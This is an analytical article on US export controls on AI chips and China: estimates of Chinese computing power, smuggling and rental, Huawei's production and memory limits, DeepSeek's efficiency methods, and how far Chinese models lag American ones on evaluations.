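The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic total. The estimates for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations that drew each unknown at random from a plausible range, many thousands of times. The results are sensitive to news. The median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that people at the server maker Super Micro had helped send about $2.5 billion of servers to China.

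The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The four estimates are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest at once, so if their ranges are right, the range for the total is probably too wide. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backward from the computing power that Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million, though with ranges this wide, such a close match is partly luck.

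A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If this figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If it refers to 8-bit calculations, it equals only 0.8 million.

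The smuggling figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Nanos and colleagues (2026) estimate 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips, which would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if all were H200s, or 2.1 million if all were B200s. Their estimate includes shipments after 2025.

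Rented chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so a server in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts toward the owner's total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount China rents anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is nearly half of all advanced AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022, so it is a ceiling rather than a realistic estimate.

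ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on chips rented overseas, because data takes time to travel to and from China. But a delay between Beijing and Malaysia hardly matters if all the chips training a model are in one building. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

### Annual output and installed stock

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent went to China, including chips that China made itself. The US share is about seven times China's. Including ChinaTalk's figure of one million rented H100-equivalents would add about five percentage points to China's share and reduce the US lead to about five times. Counts of known data centres are less complete. A 2026 Federal Reserve note includes only Chinese systems that researchers have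 verified, and treats the result as a lower bound.

The gap in annual production is far larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, about 26 times as many. Stock is the better measure of what Chinese developers can use today, while production is the better measure of the supply they would still have if the US cut off every foreign source.

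If that happened, the lead in stock would soon approach the lead in production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the latest year provide 60 percent of the computing power of all chips ever sold (1 − 1/2.5).

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also understates the gap between the two countries. IFP estimates that Nvidia accounts for about 63 percent of American AI chip output, while ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for 78 percent of China's domestic chips. Counting every company's chips would widen the gap by roughly a quarter. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

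National totals do not show how many chips a developer can use together, which matters for training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Raw speed and memory bandwidth

H100-equivalents measure calculating speed, which matters most for training, but running finished models often depends more on memory bandwidth. China's 1.5 million H20s equal 224,000 H100s by speed but about 1.8 million by bandwidth.

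Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on calculating speed. Epoch AI calculated that the chips Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory would equal about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output by speed in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028. The shares would be 1.4 percent and 3.2 percent by bandwidth. Memory has improved more slowly than calculating speed for all chipmakers, so being three or four years behind leaves Huawei with a smaller gap in bandwidth.

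Bandwidth also leaves out things that matter for running models, such as communication between chips, which an Epoch AI index includes. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Most of the new chips were American, so raw speed may understate the US lead in running agents.

### What analysts expected for 2026

In October 2025, IFP estimated that American production in 2026 would be 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei's would be 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent of the American total. In McGuire's generous case, published two months later, Huawei's output falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. In a middle case with half as many chips, it falls to 1 percent in 2027.

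| Estimate | Huawei's AI chips in 2025 | In 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2025 | – | – | 1–2% of US output |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | About 2% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Just under 4% of Nvidia's |

Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 matches McGuire's deliberately generous figure and is four times the 200,000 that the Commerce Department gave in June 2025. The department seems to have seriously underestimated how China would adapt, unless it meant only chips made entirely in China. Huawei built many of its 2025 chips from TSMC dies and Korean memory.

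Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to about 230,000 B300s, 45 percent above the top of IFP's range. But Nvidia's output also exceeded IFP's forecast, by about 40 percent. If Nvidia still accounts for 63 percent of American production, Huawei's output equals about 2.4 percent of the US total. IFP therefore underestimated both companies but was roughly right about the gap.

Huawei's revenue forecast casts some doubt on the figure of 1.5 million chips, which The Wall Street Journal also reported as Huawei's own expectation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says the company expects $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. That would average $8,000 per chip across 1.5 million chips, whereas Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's best new chip. The average could be lower because cheaper models make up half the total and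 Huawei keeps some chips for its own data centres, but Huawei could also be selling fewer chips.

McGuire's 2 percent for 2027 may prove too low because it assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 950 that year. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the 960, by three quarters of a year. The 960 should be twice as powerful as the 950, so if it made up half of the four million chips in the generous case, Huawei's share would be 3 percent. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

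### Memory

Huawei beat IFP's forecast mainly with a chip that does not need the restricted memory. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips as follows:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower type of memory similar to that in phones
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
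- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled memory

The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei designed around this limit by intending the chip for the stage in which a model processes a user's request, which needs more calculation and less memory traffic than generating the answer. Without the 950PR, Huawei's output would be about 130,000 B300-equivalents, which is within IFP's range.

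Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the restriction took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026, so the purchases postponed much of the restriction's effect by about two years. Huawei's output in 2027 will be the first good evidence of what it can make without that stock.

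Analysts disagree about how soon Chinese memory can replace foreign memory. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* describes CXMT as already shipping an equivalent of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, and calls the Chinese lag "one cycle, not one decade". Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may be too high. Removing all of them would lower Huawei's estimated 2026 output by only about 14 percent. A similar delay would matter much more in 2028, when Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will use 100,000 wafers a month for this memory, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026.

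Even on that assumption, more memory does not close the gap. Epoch AI breaks down Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese memory alone into two factors:

lead in output = lead in usable memory × lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory

This is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200, for 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, for 2028. China catches up quickly in memory, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the overall lead only halves.

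### Yield, machines and diversion

IFP cited reports that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI dies worked, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei has since made its dies smaller, which forecasts based on the old yields don't account for. The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. If 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave 18 percent of the larger AI dies usable and 35 percent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer, though each die holds less circuitry.

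China's stock of chipmaking machines limits how many wafers it can process. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and expected Ascend production to need no more than 20,000 a month. At sixty dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would make about 1.4 million two-die chips a year with a 20 percent yield, but only 360,000 with a 5 percent yield. Memory is therefore the tighter limit unless yields are near the bottom of IFP's range.

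Machines that bond one die to another may matter more in the 2030s. Huawei plans to use its LogicFolding technique in an Ascend chip for the first time in 2030, and export controls don't cover most bonding equipment. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Chinese factories may be buying ahead of a ban, as they did with etching and lithography machines.

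Smuggling changes the estimates most in the short run. IFP calculated that American companies would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese companies in 2026 if Washington banned all chip sales to China and nobody smuggled chips. If smugglers took 4 percent of American output, the ratio would fall to about 12, because China would get more computing power from smuggled chips than from those it made itself.

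Legal sales could have had an even larger effect. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Beijing refused the H20 and has since restricted the much better H200 too, which suggests that the refusal was serious, although McGuire had thought it was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

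### Who makes the estimates

Most of these estimates come from people with a position on the controls. McGuire helped shape them, and IFP wants a ban on all sales to China of the lithography machines that can make AI chips. Epoch AI thanks Saif Khan, who co-wrote the IFP study and argued in 2020 for keeping China dependent on foreign chips, for comments on its Huawei report. On the other side, Nvidia gains if officials believe Huawei is catching up.

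The estimates are also not fully independent, because IFP, McGuire and Epoch AI all use SemiAnalysis's figures for Chinese production. IFP's low figure of 62,000 came from a SemiAnalysis forecast that a memory shortage would more than halve Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that output rose instead.

Some of these estimates reached Congress without the conditions attached to them. Feith's June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), cited IFP's figure of 1 to 2 percent as evidence that the controls were working, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate as evidence that enforcement was failing. Both points can be true, but IFP's figure covers only what Huawei makes, so it is a poor measure of how much computing power China has.

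### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

The December 2026 scenarios from Rhodium Group compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. The loose policy scenario lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, while the strict one curbs renting and smuggling and ends H200 sales. The table gives the ratios for 2030 and, in brackets, Chinese computing power per 100 units in the United States.

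| Policy | Weak Chinese production | Strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5 (20 units) | 3 (33 units) |
| Strict | 17 (6 units) | 5 (20 units) |
| Effect of strictness | 12 points (14 units) | 2 points (13 units) |

Assuming that the American total is the same in every case, a strict policy takes away about 14 units of foreign computing power whether or not China expands its production. That is 70 percent of what Chinese firms would otherwise have if their own industry is weak, but only 40 percent if it is strong. The policy's benefit as measured by the ratio therefore shrinks from 12 points to 2 if China expands its production.

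Chinese production is the decisive unknown because it affects the outcome as much as the policy does, and Washington does not control it. Under the strict policy, strong rather than weak production adds about 14 units, which offsets the policy's entire reduction. The policy may also affect production. If the strict policy caused strong production and the loose policy led to weak production, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 under both policies.

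Washington would still have more leverage under the loose policy. Chinese firms would get about 14 of their 20 units from American suppliers, and Washington could threaten to cut off that supply. Under the strict policy, nearly all 20 would come from Chinese factories, which could keep expanding.

Epoch AI's forecasts make the weak case look more likely. In its optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia alone should make in 2028. China would probably have to exceed that scenario for its firms to have a fifth of the American total by 2030 without foreign chips. But IFP treated high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026, and half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for that year probably don't use it. Another workaround of that size before 2030 would make the strong case more plausible.

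## What Chinese AI developers achieved with fewer chips

The controls were meant to slow Chinese AI as well as Chinese chipmaking. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. That was about the average gap since 2023, even though the United States had five to seven times as much computing power. Chinese developers kept up by getting more work out of each chip and by learning from American models. Several still name computing power as a main constraint.

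### How DeepSeek coped with a slow link

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). The H800 has a slowed link between chips, so DeepSeek had to economise on communication between them, even though the design it had chosen needs a lot of it.

V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text. This design is called a mixture of experts. In most layers, a small routing network picks eight of 256 specialised blocks, or experts, and the others stay idle. Calculation depends mostly on the number of active parameters, so V3 needs about an eighteenth as much as a model of the same size that uses all of them.

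The experts don't fit on one chip. DeepSeek spread them over many, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in every such layer. According to DeepSeek's technical report, this would have taken about as long as the calculation itself. Its engineers reduced the delay in four steps:

1. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers, each of which holds eight chips.
2. They sent the token's data across the network once per server instead of once per expert, and had the chips inside the server pass it on. Even the H800's slowed link was about three times as fast as the network between servers.
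3. They split the work into two streams, so that a chip could calculate on one while data from the other was travelling.
4. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for handling this traffic.

Suppose calculation and communication would each take 50 seconds. A chip that does one after the other needs 100 seconds, while a chip that does both at once, with 112 units left for calculation, needs about 59.

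DeepSeek also used less precise numbers, doing most of V3's multiplications in 8 bits. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that 16-bit calculations are faster than 32-bit ones and use half the memory. The same reasoning favours 8-bit numbers over 16-bit ones. But DeepSeek's 8-bit format has only eight values from 1 up to 2, so numbers must be rounded, and the small errors accumulate when a chip adds thousands of products. To limit these errors, DeepSeek kept running totals in 32 bits and gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor.

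V3's final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 is good evidence that engineers can compensate for slow links between chips. But the H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so V3 is poor evidence that they can do without fast chips.

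### Learning from American models

A developer can also save computing power by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts has to make about 1,000 attempts to produce one correct solution to train on. A stronger model that succeeds half the time has to make about two.

In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and found that American firms were helping to supply training data. If the committee is right, Chinese developers adapted in a way that no chip threshold could block, because extracting a model's capabilities, known as distillation, requires access to the model and not to the chips that trained it. But distillation also tends to keep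 them behind, since they can copy an American model only after they can use it.

### Training on Chinese chips

In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese AI chips, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. If each chip was as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, the cluster equalled about 38,500 H100s, or 3 percent of the world's largest AI data centre.

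China Telecom, a state-owned operator, followed in early December with Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion at a time. It trained the model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to American AI software. The Ascend has a lot of computing power but is relatively weak at vector operations, the simpler steps between large matrix multiplications. China Telecom and Huawei adjusted the model and the training system to suit the chip, which raised training speed by 15 to 30 percent. China Telecom also livestreamed the status of its cluster for three days, which makes its claim about the hardware more credible than an announcement alone would.

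Those 8,192 chips have a combined peak speed equal to about 6,300 H100s, three times that of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3, yet the model trained on them has less than half as many active parameters as V3. This comparison doesn't account for how long each run took or how much text each model was trained on. Still, these cases provide stronger evidence that Chinese chips can train large models than that they can do so efficiently or produce a leading model.

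### What MiniMax says it lacks

On 3 December, the Shanghai developer MiniMax released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active. Three days later, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, scored the model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it.

In its account of M4, MiniMax (2026) singles out the capacity of high-bandwidth memory. While a model generates text, the chip stores intermediate results for all the preceding text, and with long texts these fill the memory. M4 needs only a small part of these results at each step, so MiniMax keeps most of them on ordinary solid-state drives. It predicts which ones the next layer will need and loads them while the chip is still working on the current layer.

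MiniMax reports that its M4 model running on Huawei's 950DT chip generates three times as much text as Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, running on Nvidia's GB300. The 950DT has half the memory and 13 percent of the computing power of the GB300. But the comparison changes both the model and the chip, so the result reflects M4's design and does not show that the 950DT is competitive. An American company could build a similar model and run it on the GB300.

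Yan also had an interest in blaming chips, because MiniMax's previous model, M3, had disappointed and the company's shares were 88 percent below their peak. However, *MiniMax创始人复盘过去一年* (Liu, 2026) reports that he also blamed other shortcomings: a year earlier, MiniMax had lacked a good enough model design, enough high-quality data and a large system for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Other companies' complaints make the chip shortage more believable. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that China's leading developers have repeatedly named access to computing power as a core constraint on competing at the frontier.

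### How far behind the models are

Official testers usually look for an American model that scored about as well as the Chinese one and count the months between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro with tests of hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index.

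Other measures compare scores in percentage terms. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later figure.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
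| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and US models, index of many tests | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Performance scores | 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Performance scores | About 3% |

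The percentages make the gap look smaller partly because many tests are now so easy that the best models get similar scores. On the three mathematics tests in the May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

CAISI's overall scale accounts for the difficulty of each task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

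DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months older. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and included unpublished ones, which developers cannot train for. A difference of a month or two between testers' estimates means little in any case. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models come out at intervals and rarely have equal scores. The lag is therefore longer when counted from the last American model that a Chinese one surpassed than from the first that it failed to match.

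The choice of test mattered even more for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a comparison by the evaluator Arena, it beat leading American models at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

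The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak results. That would fit, because a model trained on another model's answers learns mainly the skills those answers demonstrate, and American developers use safeguards to limit their models' help with hacking.

Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, so it cannot show how far behind Chinese models were before the October 2022 rules. Since 2023 the lag has fluctuated without clearly growing, which counts against the forecast, attributed to BIS officials by Goujon and colleagues, that it would grow. By mid-2026 American developers had been using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were expected to put that forecast to the test, for more than a year.

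But if progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that open models might not repeat them. By November some observers expected the gap to widen. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. That would still be within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023. A CNBC report cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) said scarcer Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

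### Whether efficiency defeated the controls

Critics can argue that the controls left developers a way to adapt, because a limit on chips does not limit what a developer gets out of each one. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted toward techniques that save computing power, such as compressing models. Chinese developers also copied more open-source language-model code around the time of major US policy moves. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 for American developers. This increase is small, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the controls caused it.

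Martijn Rasser, who defended the controls in December 2022, replies in The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw computing power "aren't substitutes at the frontier". Goujon and colleagues had made the same point about R1. James Sanders of CNAS adds that pushing the frontier takes ever more computing power, while reaching any given level takes less and less. A simple formula combines these two trends:

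lag in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective computing power)

Effective computing power is the number of chips multiplied by how much current methods get out of each one. Suppose both sides quadruple their chips and triple the efficiency of their methods every year. Effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year, and a developer with a fifth of its rival's chips stays about eight months behind (log 5 ÷ log 12 = 0.65 years).

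This is close to the measured gap, so one would expect a lag of some months if the shortage still mattered. The formula leaves out distillation, talent and data, and it treats each country's total computing power as if it all went into one model. It also suggests that the controls have a modest effect, since doubling the American advantage adds only about three months to the lag. If the United States would have had 2.5 times as much computing power as China without the controls, instead of five times, the controls account for roughly three of the eight months. If Chinese developers had to rely on Huawei's output alone, with Nvidia's currently 26 times as large, the lag would approach 16 months.

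Rasser's reading therefore fits the evidence better, though it doesn't make the officials' forecast correct. They were right that chips would matter but seem to have overestimated how visible the effect would be.

### Training, serving and experimenting

A developer needs chips to train a model, to run it for users and to test ideas for the next one. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, a tiny fraction of China's total, so a national shortage would not necessarily stop a well-supplied company from training one good model.

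Serving a model takes more chips as its users increase, but Chinese hardware is better suited to this work. On 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its software for running models on Ascend chips. Chi and Xu infer from DeepSeek's figures that one chip earns about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip in constant use by customers would generate its purchase price in revenue, not profit, in about seven weeks.

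Chinese models are also cheap to use. UK AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. These estimates use list prices, which show what customers pay but not how many customers China's chips could serve at once. DeepSeek's advantage was smaller against GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests and up to 41 percent more on the other two.

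The shortage probably hurts experiments most. MiniMax uses 30 to 40 percent of its research and development computing power for reinforcement learning and evaluation. Liu reports that for two months before M4's release, the company had 30 to 40 training runs or experiments going at once on roughly 10,000 chips. That leaves about 300 chips for each. A rival with 100,000 chips could test ten times as many ideas, or test the same ones at ten times the scale.

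Efficient serving helps here too, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model to generate attempts. Developers have to run experiments to find methods that save computing power, so a developer short of chips will find them more slowly unless a competitor publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did.
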